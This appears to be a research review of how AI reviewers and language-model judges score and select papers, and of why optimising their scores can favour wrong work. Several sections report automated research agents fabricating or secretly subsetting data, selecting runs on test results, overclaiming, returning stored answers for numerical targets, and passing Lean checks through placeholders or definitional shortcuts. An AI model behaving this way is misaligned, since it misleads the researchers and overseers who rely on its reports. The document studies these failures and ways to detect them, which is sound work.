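The strongest evidence in favour of AI reviewers concerns the reviews they write. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared these with human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help authors improve a paper before they submit it to a journal. The comparison was demanding, because 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the human review they had received as high or very high quality.

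The study covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper, and in one condition it received the same instructions as the human reviewers. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI review with the human one, overall and in up to seven areas such as methods, weaknesses and use of sources. It ranked the AI review higher in at least 87% of pairs, overall and in every area. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and contained no fabricated sources.

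The main judge was a language model, so it could have preferred the AI reviews for their style. King and Worthington tested this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style and by comparing only reviews of similar length. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage in both tests. Three former journal editors, who didn't know that any of the reviews came from an AI model, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The language-model judge first ranked the reviews without seeing the papers. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when the judge also had the manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

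In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) objects that a language model produced the criteria for comparison, that few of the papers were qualitative, and that the editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects. Erz still agrees that language models are excellent at reviewing papers.

Other comparisons had similar but less dramatic results. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that authors and committee members at the AAAI-26 conference rated AI reviews above human ones at identifying technical errors. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked expert scientists to judge each criticism separately, and GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) attributes the value of AI reviews mainly to breadth. They covered more of the concerns that people had raised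 than an individual human reviewer did, but most of this advantage disappeared after adjusting for review length.

### Does a useful review imply a score that is safe to optimize?

An author can use a review without trusting all of it. If nine of ten complaints are right, the author can fix those nine problems and ignore the tenth complaint. A selection system uses only the score, so how well it selects depends on whether the problems in the review lower the score by the right amount.

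Suppose that 30% of candidates are correct, and that a reviewer finds the decisive error in 80% of the wrong ones and raises a false alarm about 10% of the correct ones. If the system rejects every candidate in which the reviewer reports a decisive error, it accepts 27 correct and 14 wrong candidates out of 100, and precision rises from 30% to 66%. Now suppose the reviewer writes the same reviews but gives a passing mark to half of the wrong candidates whose errors it found. The system then accepts 42 wrong candidates and precision is only 39%, although the reviews are just as useful to an author.

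A language-model judge may identify a flaw in a paper and still score it highly. GPT-5.4, for example, approved a research proposal after identifying an important omission in it. King and Worthington didn't test for this, because they compared the reviews and not whether scores could pick the more correct paper. They also say that they didn't measure how much revising in response to the reviews improved the papers.

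The papers in the study were not written to satisfy this reviewer. Many of the human reviews predate ChatGPT. A reviewer's error rates on ordinary papers may not hold for papers that remain after repeated selection or revision.

One of King and Worthington's own proposals would create that pressure. As Turner describes it, a journal could publish an official prompt for AI review, and authors would revise their papers against it, then submit them with the final AI review. If a paper has five errors and the reviewer finds four, an honest author ends up with a much better paper. But an author who deletes the sentences that exposed the errors can get an equally clean review. The proposal offers some protection by letting the editor run a second review with a private prompt and call in human reviewers for hard cases.

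A model's score can be safe only if the model can recognize many problems, and a useful review is good evidence that it can. But a useful review isn't enough to show that the score is safe, even if the model reviews better than humans do, because human reviewers' scores might also fail if a system searched a thousand drafts for the one they liked best.

### When selection helps

Selection can raise correctness only if the candidates differ in correctness. If all sixteen candidates are write-ups of the same failed experiment, the judge can at best pick one that describes the failure honestly. Selection also can't help when a generator solves a problem on every attempt or on none, as probably happened with many of Zhou's programming problems. Judges are therefore most useful when a system pursues different ideas or methods, some much better than others, and for removing clearly bad work.

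The judge must also be able to tell correct research from incorrect research, and its score must reflect the difference. It can find contradictions, faulty derivations and conclusions that go beyond a table by reading the paper, but the text doesn't show whether an unreported run failed. A model's background knowledge can sometimes supply what the text leaves out. The models in Yang and Shi's experiment may have known something about the tables, which had been public for years, but a model is less likely to have such knowledge about a new finding. The result also depends on what the judge is scoring for. Sonnet raised precision when its instructions concerned truth, while the harness tuned to ratings of novelty and quality lowered it.

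Developers can test this condition if they know which candidates are correct for some tasks. They need about 85 candidates for the same task to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between score and correctness. A sample spread across many tasks can give a misleadingly high correlation, as Landesberg's did.

Finally, selection pressure should be modest. Yang and Shi's selection step kept a third of the drafts. If scores follow a normal distribution, this raises the average score by just over one standard deviation, about as much as picking the best of four. Landesberg's main results also come from choices among two or four answers, with no repeated optimization. Under the same normal assumption, picking the best of four gives 58% of the gain from the best of 16, and nearly a third of the gain from the best of 1,000. A developer who stops at four keeps much of the benefit and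 has far fewer chances of selecting a rare, large error. But if higher-scoring candidates tend to be less valid, even choosing between two does harm.

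## Does this happen in automated research systems?

Most of the experiments so far gave a judge prepared texts, short answers or narrow claims. A complete research system also runs experiments, and its other checks may stop a bad result before a judge reads about it. To observe the problem in such a system, researchers would have to let it select papers by a judge's score and then check those papers independently. Each study of a whole system does part of this, and the rest of the evidence has to come from the experiments on judges.

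### The judges inside the AI Scientist

The AI Scientist uses language models to make choices at several points, but its automated reviewer makes few of them. Yamada and colleagues describe a version that writes its own code and tries a tree of many experiment variants. GPT-4o selects which variants to develop further, based on performance, how training progressed and the quality of the plots. At the end of each of four stages, a language model picks the variant that the next stage builds on, whereas the automated reviewer reads only the finished paper.

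This automated reviewer would be lenient if used to select papers. It was tested on 2025 ICLR submissions, which were too recent to be in its model's training data, and it accepted 83% of the papers that the conference had accepted and 52% of those that the conference had rejected. In a NeurIPS experiment where two human committees judged the same papers, one committee accepted 48% of the papers that the other accepted and 17% of those that the other rejected. Balanced accuracy is 66% for both the automated reviewer and the human committee, but this measure gives equal weight to the two kinds of error, and in selection, wrongly accepting a paper does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. If 30% of papers merit acceptance, they would make up 41% of the papers that the automated reviewer accepts and 55% of those that a human committee accepts. The comparison is rough because the two conferences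 received different papers, and a rejected paper isn't necessarily wrong.

Yamada and colleagues also found that the reviewer gave higher scores to papers written with newer models, and concluded that quality is improving. Newer models probably run better experiments, but they also write better, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

### What the workshop acceptance showed

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop, with the organizers' consent. Team members chose papers that fit the topic, were well formatted and had code that correctly implemented the idea, but they didn't edit them. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two fell short of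 the threshold. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

So the system can produce a paper that satisfies human reviewers who apply a modest standard. This is weak evidence about selection by a language-model judge, because people chose the three papers. The successful paper also reported a negative result rather than the kind of bold claim a judge might favour, although the workshop had asked for negative results. The team's own researchers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference, and they list incorrect implementations and inaccurate citations among the system's common faults.

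### Data that the papers didn't mention

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) independently tested two open-source systems, the AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory. The AI Scientist's original coding model was no longer available, so they replaced it with OpenAI's o3-mini. To rule out memorized answers, they invented a task in which a program has to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule.

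In one experiment, researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest method could hardly score above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs, although it hadn't looked at the test labels. In these runs and one other, it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own dataset, and the papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

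A judge that couldn't see the code would probably prefer a paper reporting 100% accuracy to an honest one reporting 79%. This is an inference, since Luo and colleagues didn't have a judge choose among these papers. They suspect that the system's internal feedback favours quick routes to high performance, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

### Reporting the run that looks best

Luo and colleagues also looked for *post-hoc selection bias*, which arises when researchers try several methods on the test data and report the one that looks best. In machine learning, researchers normally train on one part of the data, use a second part (the validation set) to choose between methods, and keep a third (the test set) to measure the chosen method. Choosing by test results biases that measurement upwards.

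From each of 20 projects, the team took five runs that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They gave all five to the part of the system that chooses which run to continue with or report. Then they reversed the test results, so that the run with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and changed nothing else. If the system ignored test results, its choices would stay the same. With ten repetitions per project, there were 200 choices in each condition:

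| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist, original | AI Scientist, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

After the reversal, the AI Scientist almost half the time chose the run with the best test result and the worst training and validation results. Agent Laboratory also responded to the test results, but less strongly.

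The experiment shows that test results affect the choice, but it doesn't measure how much published results are inflated. If five methods all had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about 2 points too accurate on a test set of 500 examples, but only about 0.5 points too accurate on the 10,000 examples that Luo and colleagues used. The real inflation would be smaller because the methods are all tested on the same examples, so their errors overlap. Inflation grows when a system tries many more methods or keeps adjusting one until its test result looks good.

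This bias is different from a judge's preference for persuasive prose. The test results are real measurements, and Luo and colleagues changed the numbers without changing the writing style. The bias is an ordinary case of the winner's curse. Developers can prevent it by hiding the test results until the system has made its choice, but that would not affect a preference for confident wording.

But both problems are hard to see in the finished paper, which describes the chosen run and leaves out the others. When Luo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only the papers, it flagged post-hoc selection in 32% of the projects with post-hoc selection and 25% of those without.

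When the prompt included the best known result on each of 20 datasets, 47% of the AI Scientist's choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% without that information. But neither system seemed to choose between two equally valid measures of accuracy based on which made its results look better.

### AI authors and AI reviewers

*LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference in which AI reviewers decided which papers to accept by judging their text. The study took 100 human-written ICLR papers on ten topics and had a system built on DeepSeek models write papers from the same keywords. For each paper, the system searched the literature, chose an idea, planned experiments and wrote the text. Three simulated reviewers scored each paper, read a simulated author reply and revised their reviews, and an area chair then added a score. Papers that averaged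 at least 6 out of 10 were accepted.

The AI reviewers accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. The average scores were only 0.28 points apart, at 6.21 and 5.94, but the acceptance threshold fell between them, so the acceptance rates differed widely. Reviewers built on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 also favoured the AI-written papers.

To save time and computing, Li and colleagues had the model predict the result of every experiment in the AI-written papers instead of running it. Some predictions may have been close to the truth, but a paper that presents them as measurements is false in an important respect. The 78% is therefore better evidence that these reviewers can't recognize invented results than that they prefer AI-written papers of equal quality. It also doesn't show how often a system that runs its experiments would get false results accepted.

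The human check covered the 15 pairs of AI-written and human-written papers on the same keywords with the largest differences in score. The AI-written papers in these pairs averaged 6.50 and the human-written ones 5.68, but human annotators preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI-written one in 33.3%. With so few pairs, this isn't convincing evidence that the human-written papers were better, but it suggests that people didn't share the AI reviewers' strong preference. The AI reviewers' errors are also likely to be largest in pairs with extreme score differences, so people and models might agree more often on the rest. The annotators compared overall quality and didn't check whether the results were correct.

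Li and colleagues then had a model revise the rejected papers in response to the reviews. The average score of the 22 rejected AI-written papers rose from 5.79 to 6.09, and all of them passed after at most two revisions. People compared these papers with their first revisions and found improvements on 81 of the 174 criticisms that changes to the text could address. Rewriting could not address another 56 criticisms. The revisions were more than cosmetic, but better explanations of invented results still helped get the papers accepted.

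### Revising with new experiments

A system that can run experiments has a legitimate way to raise its score. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave such a system 25 rejected and five borderline-accepted ICLR papers with their code. In each of five rounds, the system could change the code, run new experiments and revise the text, but not replace the central idea. An AI reviewer then assessed the new version, and its review guided the next round. In the main condition, the original human reviews guided the first round.

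The team also had the papers scored by Stanford Reviewer, a separate AI reviewer whose reviews the system never saw:

| AI reviewer | Original papers | Best revisions | Papers scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppliedScientist's own | 5.37 | 6.53 | 12 → 30 of 30 |
| Stanford Reviewer | 5.50 | 6.15 | 3 → 19 of 30 |

Scores clearly rose, but these figures overstate the rise because they use the highest-scoring revision of each paper. If these two reviewers' scores for an unchanged paper were as noisy as those of most AI reviewers that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested, the highest of five scores would be almost 0.6 points too high on average. Average scores, which don't depend on picking the best version, also rose from round to round.

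In a control condition, the system received the same general instruction in every round to review its own work. It could still run experiments but improved much less, so the reviews contributed to the gain. They may have pointed out real weaknesses or shown the system what this reviewer rewards, and the scores alone can't separate these explanations.

Vats and colleagues take the second reviewer's agreement as a sign that quality really improved. The agreement does make it less likely that the system only exploited quirks of its own reviewer. But two AI reviewers can share a weakness, as Zhou's judges from different model families did, and both reviewers here read the manuscript instead of rerunning the experiments.

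The kinds of weakness that the system fixed are somewhat reassuring. Vats and colleagues report that it resolved 128 of 150 problems with execution, such as missing comparisons or unclear writing, but only two of 18 problems with the idea itself. If the system had just learned to get objections withdrawn without fixing the problems, we might expect more success on novelty, which depends heavily on presentation. However, the counts include only weaknesses that an AI reviewer raised, so they leave out any errors it missed.

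Vats and colleagues checked some of the reviewer's work by hand. At the end, 17 objections about ideas remained. Of these, 14 cited earlier papers, and all 23 cited papers existed and supported the objections. This validates those 14 objections but not the new experimental results.

The reviewer also had no memory of earlier versions. This prevents old scores from influencing new ones, but means the reviewer can't detect when an unfavourable result disappears between drafts.

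### Evidence for a milder view

Agents don't seem to try to manipulate reviewers on their own. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and software on 100 tasks based on published research in seven fields. Another AI agent searched the 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure, using the code, data and logs as well as the reports. It agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs. Across all 800, it found only one borderline case of an agent exploiting a reviewer's biases or relying too heavily on an automated score.

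This is encouraging, but the agents had little opportunity to tailor their reports to a judge. They received only a description of earlier work and an unresolved problem, and they never saw the criteria for judging their runs. No judge selected among their reports or sent them back to be revised for a higher score, so the study shows how agents behave without that pressure.

When the task had a numerical target, some agents exploited it. One had to learn from data how to solve a family of equations, but it found the exact solution to a test case in the instructions and submitted that without reading the training data. Another wrote a genuine search program but set it to return a stored answer by default. Fei and colleagues describe these as individual cases. The tasks with numerical targets also differed from the others in subject.

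A judge can also favour papers that are misleading even though nobody wrote them to deceive. Overclaiming or hiding negative results occurred in 78.1% of the runs. In one run, the agent reported that its simple model had 22.4% lower error than a neural network. The network had barely learned anything, and the agent called the finding "uninterpretable" in its own review but left the claim in the abstract. A judge that rewards confident claims would have many such reports to select from. Even a judge that recognized these problems perfectly would often have only flawed drafts to choose from. If four independent drafts each had a 78.1% chance of having at least one of these problems, all four would be flawed 37% of the time.

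*The Agentic Scientist* provides more direct evidence that a reviewer's score can follow real performance. Sakana AI ran its system on five machine-learning tasks with 14 combinations of model and coding software, which produced 70 papers. The system chose which method to write up based on a program's measurements of how well each one worked, not on the reviewer's score. Papers about better-performing methods tended to receive higher reviewer scores on four of the five tasks. When the team ranked the papers within each task and combined the rankings, the correlation between performance and reviewer score was 0.44.

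If scores and performance were normally distributed with this correlation, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 papers would improve performance by 0.78 standard deviations, or 44% of the gain from a perfect judge. This improvement is useful, and differences in task difficulty can't explain it because the comparison is within tasks.

There are two reasons to expect a weaker correlation between review scores and performance in practice. First, the papers came from different models, and a stronger model is likely both to find a better method and to write a better paper, so the correlation could be weaker among drafts by a single model. Second, a reviewer can reward good performance by reading the numbers in the paper. Here a separate program produced those numbers, but the AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy on data it had generated itself, and that would also look like good performance.

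The system's developers found exaggeration in a paper they prepared for a conference using a development version of the system. The human authors changed "significantly exceeds" to "performs on par with" in the draft's comparison of a new training method with the standard one. They also added statistical analyses and removed citations that didn't support the text. Such editing may prevent some of the harm, at least when people submit one paper and check it closely.

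### What field data are missing

None of these studies follows a research system in everyday use. Such a study would need to record every draft, its score and whether the users kept it, and to independently check both the kept and the discarded drafts. Without checks of the discarded drafts, researchers can't tell whether a high share of wrong papers comes from poor selection by the judge or from a generator that produces few correct ones.

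We also don't know how much selection pressure users apply. Someone who generates a hundred papers and submits the five with the highest scores applies more than someone who asks for one paper and edits it carefully. The harm could be much larger when users select from many papers, but the published experiments on whole systems don't vary the number of finished papers from which a judge chooses.

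Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, where other researchers can often repeat an experiment within hours or days. Fei and colleagues covered more fields, but only with tasks agents could complete on a computer. In laboratory science, where checking a result can take months, a false result selected by a judge could guide further work for much longer before anyone noticed.

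## Which changes to judging reduce the gap?

Developers can change who judges, how the judge reaches its verdict, what evidence it sees, or how strongly the system selects on the judge's score. The easier changes mostly leave the judge reading the same text, which limits how much they can reduce the gap.

### Adding judges

Zhou formed a panel of three judges, a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model, and accepted an answer only if all three did. After self-play training, the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong arithmetic answers in its best run and 65% on average over three runs. In the best run, the strictest judge accepted 57% on its own, so adding the other two lowered the rate by only two percentage points.

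Training against the panel widened the gap. The panel accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before training and 73% after, while accuracy stayed the same. A larger Qwen judge not used in training accepted 56% before and 85% after, compared with 77% after training against a single judge.

Panels of judges help more when the work they judge has not been optimized to raise their scores. The strictest single judge accepted 26% of wrong programs from an untrained model, while a panel of three judges who all had to agree accepted 16%. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted only 7%.

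Averaging many judges' scores helps little because, like averaging several readings by one judge, it removes noise but not a preference that all the judges share. In the earlier model, where persuasiveness has twice the weight of validity, the winner of 16 candidates has a validity of 0.72 with one judge and only 0.79 with unlimited judges. A single judge that gave persuasiveness half as much weight would reach 1.02.

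Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A formula from survey statistics converts the overlap into a number of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges and an average correlation of φ = 0.39 between their errors, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could never raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

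Many of these sentences were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the nine judges were also equivalent to only two independent judges on a preference test with fixed answers. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since their errors were almost as strongly correlated as those of models from the same company. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

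A panel that requires unanimity also rejects more correct work. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had models look for faults in programs that had passed their visible tests. Eight readings by one model flagged 30% of the defective programs and 16% of the correct ones. Pooling twenty readings from three models raised these figures to 48% and 36%. If 30% of a system's programs were correct and it kept only those that no reading flagged, 34% of the kept programs would be correct with eight readings and 35% with twenty.

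Using a better judge usually helps more than using several similar ones. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the panel, although identifying the best judge requires known answers. Better judges are still biased, however. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges by adding harmless padding to answers. A measure of bias towards the padded answers fell from 0.55 for a small model to about 0.13 for a stronger one.

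### Committing to an answer first

When a judge wrote its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, it accepted only about 1% of wrong arithmetic answers. Zhou also tried this as a way to choose among 16 programs. The table gives the judge-truth gap in percentage points:

| Judge (parameters) | Judges the program directly | Writes its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 58.8 | 63.7 |
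| Qwen3 (4 billion) | – | 30.8 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 37.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | – | 22.5 |

The smallest judge did worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. The 8-billion-parameter judge improved, and the 14-billion-parameter one had almost the same gap. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap was zero with a single program and 23 points with 16, so selection still found programs that the judge wrongly accepted. A judge can also shrink the gap by rejecting more programs, correct and incorrect alike, so these figures alone don't show that the chosen programs were correct more often.

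The evidence is stronger for training. Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with a judge that solved each question without seeing the candidate's answer and rewarded only answers that matched its own. In three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With the ordinary judge, the false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 65% to 89%. The method also prevented inflated approval in three runs with a Gemma model. The models' accuracy at arithmetic hardly changed in either experiment.

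Solving a problem takes much more computation than giving a verdict. Zhou allowed judges up to 24,576 tokens to solve a programming problem, compared with 256 for an ordinary verdict on an arithmetic answer.

The method also works best when the judge is better at the task than the generator. In the arithmetic experiment, the judge could solve nearly all the problems, while the generator being trained got most of them wrong. Someone who only wanted correct answers could have used the judge's answers, so the method makes more sense for training a model that will later answer without the judge.

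Open-ended research is harder to judge because there is no single right answer. If a judge commits to its own hypothesis and accepts only that hypothesis, it will reject nearly every good idea, including the most original. If it accepts anything similar enough, a candidate's wording can influence it again.

Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a list of criteria or a set of executable tests, but leaves this for future work. In the learning-rate example, the judge could decide before reading any draft that a claim of improvement needs a difference of at least two standard errors and results on more than one dataset. The invented result fails both criteria, however confident the abstract is. Setting criteria in advance would stop the judge from adjusting its standards to suit a well-written draft, but the judge would still have to rely on the number of runs reported in the draft.

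### Checking more than the text

Luo and colleagues tested how well a language-model judge could detect four kinds of methodological fault in the work of AI research systems. When it saw only the paper, it did little better than chance. It was much more accurate when it also saw the logs and code, and Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both. But most of the systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed released neither seeds nor execution traces.

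Some checks don't need a model's opinion at all, but each covers only part of what makes a study correct:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | The code produces the reported numbers | Whether the code tests the claim, and whether other runs are missing from the paper |
| Held-out tests | The result holds on cases that played no part in developing it | Cases that the tests don't cover |
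| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement matches the text, and whether it matters |
| Study contract | The study followed the approved plan | Whether the result is true |

Dong compared several checks on small scientific programs, each with a log, a results file and a short report. In 49 cases Dong made the files disagree, and in 25 cases Dong wrote the same wrong number into all of them. An automatic check that traced every number to its source caught all 49 disagreements but none of the 25 consistent errors. Rerunning the programs missed four faults because the numbers were so close to zero that the error fell within the tolerance.

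A model that read the files flagged 23 of the 25 consistent errors, usually by working out the result from the code. It also flagged 12 of 74 cases meant to be clean, but eight of those contained real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. So a model can add something to automatic checks if it reads the code. These programs were small enough to work through by hand, however, and Dong warns that this may not carry over to larger ones.

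Held-out tests protect against this kind of error only if nobody uses them to choose between methods. If a system tries 50 methods and keeps the one with the best held-out result, that result tends to overstate how good the method is (the winner's curse), as any score used for selection does. Developers therefore need a final set of tests that they use only once.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the strongest check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The accompanying prose isn't part of the kernel's input, so confident wording can't affect the result. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, explain that if a proof passes and uses no unproved assumptions, it can be wrong only if the checker is. Formal checking is also practical for major results. OpenAI's agents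 took 88 hours to find their proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth external force, and formalizing and checking it took another 17 hours.

But the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem with the theorem that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set, such as a closed interval, attains its maximum. The formal version should say that there is a point where the function is at least as large as it is at every point. If "for every point" is mistakenly put before "there is a point", the statement means only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large, which is trivially true because the two points can be the same. Lean would accept a proof of this statement, but the proof wouldn't show that the function attains a maximum.

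Systems that select proofs for passing Lean's checks can end up with shortcuts. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a group of research agents that passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks by using a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they contained a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. Lean can list every assumption a proof uses, which exposes placeholders. The list can't expose a misleading definition, because that changes what the statement means rather than how the proof works.

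Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim. This is much less work than checking the proof, because the statement is usually far shorter, but models don't always do it well. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that an AI system missed in several rounds of its own review. The system kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples.

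A valid formal proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof it accompanies is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a user gave ChatGPT a wrong written proof of a true theorem and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof that fixed the mistake without mentioning it. An AI reviewer that treats the Lean file as support for the paper would accept a faulty argument.

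A proof checker doesn't judge importance, so readers still have to decide whether a result is significant (*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, 2026). If a language-model judge makes that decision, a system could select true theorems that only sound important, though this is a much smaller problem than selecting false ones.

### Fixing the study in advance

Waks and Glocker propose that a person approve a *study contract* before experimental work begins. The contract specifies the question, the data, the methods to compare, the measures and decision rules, every expected run, and the permitted scope of the conclusions. It can allow adaptation, for instance by stating when the system may stop a run early. Software then compares the contract with records of what the system did.

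A contract for the learning-rate study would list six runs on one dataset and allow conclusions only about that dataset. If the system ran each schedule ten times and reported the three best runs, the records would show 20 runs instead of six. The claim that the schedule "consistently improves accuracy" would also go beyond what the contract allows.

Even a better judge needs to know what a study's contract requires. Suppose the study's files contain no results from a second hospital. The study is incomplete if the contract requires those results, but not if it makes them optional. A judge that sees only the files can't tell whether the study is incomplete, because the files are identical in both cases.

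In Waks and Glocker's test, their software caught all eight planted faults and raised no false alarms on eight clean studies. The language-model judges missed some of the faults, but unlike the software, they were not given the contract or a rule written for each fault. It is therefore unclear how much of the software's advantage came from automatic checking and how much from the extra information.

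Contracts also have drawbacks. A person has to approve each one, and the system must be unable to alter the records. If a developer rewards agents for passing, the agents may propose narrow studies that are easy to complete. Waks and Glocker raise this possibility but haven't yet tested it.

### Scoring claims against evidence

*RIGOURATE* checks scope with fewer resources, because it needs only the paper. One model finds the passages, tables and figures relevant to a claim in the abstract or introduction. A second model scores how far the claim goes beyond them, from 0 for a well-supported claim to 1 for a clear overstatement. The full dataset contains 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models scored the claims with and without the papers' peer reviews.

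In a small demonstration, the researchers changed the wording of one claim while keeping the evidence fixed. A version that said "formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained only experiments. A version that began with "Our observations suggest" and described the effect as one of several scored 0.1. The higher score counted against the bolder wording, which a judge that rewards bold claims would have favored.

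Two human experts rated 30 claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters matched the reference scores better than much larger models without that training. Those reference scores came from language models, so the method may miss the same problems those models miss.

The score measures whether a claim is proportionate to the evidence, not whether it is correct. Invented results that support an invented conclusion would pass, like the consistent errors in Dong's experiment. The score would also be a poor optimization target, since the easiest way to avoid overstatement is to claim almost nothing. It is more useful as a filter. A system could first discard or rewrite drafts that overstate their results, then choose among the rest by other criteria.

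### Testing a judge before relying on it

Developers can also measure a judge's preference for persuasive writing by having it score confident and hedged versions of the same papers, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues did. They should add a third version with a serious flaw. If the flaw lowers the score by two points and a confident tone raises it by 0.2, the judge is reasonably safe. If each changes the score by 0.4, a confident paper with the flaw will score about as high as a hedged one without it.

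The test needs about 95 papers for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points, or 23 papers for a difference of 0.4 points. These figures assume that tone has the same effect on every paper and that a judge's marks for a single text have a standard deviation of 0.49, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's did. At the $0.25 per rewrite that Baumann and colleagues paid, two versions of 95 papers would cost about $50, plus the cost of scoring them.

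If a test shows that the judge prefers one tone, the system could rewrite all the drafts in a common style before judging them. This would not address differences in what the drafts claim. Such a test also detects only the preferences that someone thought to look for, and further optimization may produce drafts that exploit others.

### Selecting less strongly

The remaining methods keep the same judge but optimize its score less. The simplest are to compare fewer candidates or to stop training early, as Goel and colleagues did when a second grader's scores began to lag behind the first's. Both save money, but stopping when two graders disagree fails if they share the same weakness.

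*Soft best-of-N* selection picks a candidate at random but favours higher scores. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to e^(λ × score), where λ sets how strongly the score counts. If three drafts score 6, 6 and 7, the draft scoring 7 is picked 58% of the time with λ = 1 and 91% of the time with λ = 3. At λ = 0 the score has no influence, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N selection.

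Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 model-written summaries, using a score that agreed with true quality except among the top-scoring few percent, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even when only the top 5% were affected, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% higher quality than always taking the highest-scoring summary, starting at about 50 candidates. For robots, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested several settings with 75 candidate actions and found only a modest benefit, with no single setting best for both safety and completing the task.

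Another approach marks down unusual candidates, because a reward model is more likely to misjudge answers unlike those it has seen. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second model to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers and lowers a candidate's score when the prediction is poor. On school arithmetic, accuracy kept improving as the number of candidates grew, whereas with ordinary selection it rose and then fell. The method may be less suitable for research, because it could penalize original ideas for being unusual and miss confident overstatement, which is common in papers.

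*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* describes a regularized version of selection that limits how far the output can move from what the generator normally produces. With this limit, adding candidates doesn't make the result worse. But developers have to tune the limit instead of the number of candidates.

These methods reduce the harm from the judge's worst errors, but they don make it better at recognizing correct work. If the judge is good, they also give up some of the benefit of selecting by its score. Choosing the right setting requires some candidates whose correctness is known.

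### An example of an audit

Suppose a system writes 16 papers on each machine-learning question and submits the one an AI reviewer scores highest. Its developer wants to know whether 16 is too many.

The developer picks 200 questions that rerunning the experiments can settle. For each question, the system writes 16 drafts and the reviewer scores them all. The developer then finds the highest-scoring draft among the first one, two, four, eight and 16. Somebody who hasn't seen the scores reruns the experiments and checks whether each winner's main claim holds. Each time the number of drafts doubles, the winner stays the same half the time, so there are on average only three different drafts to check per question. That makes about 600 checks instead of 3,200. The invented results look like this:

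| Candidates (N) | Winner's average score | Winners whose main claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 28% |
| 2 | 5.5 | 33% |
| 4 | 5.8 | 34% |
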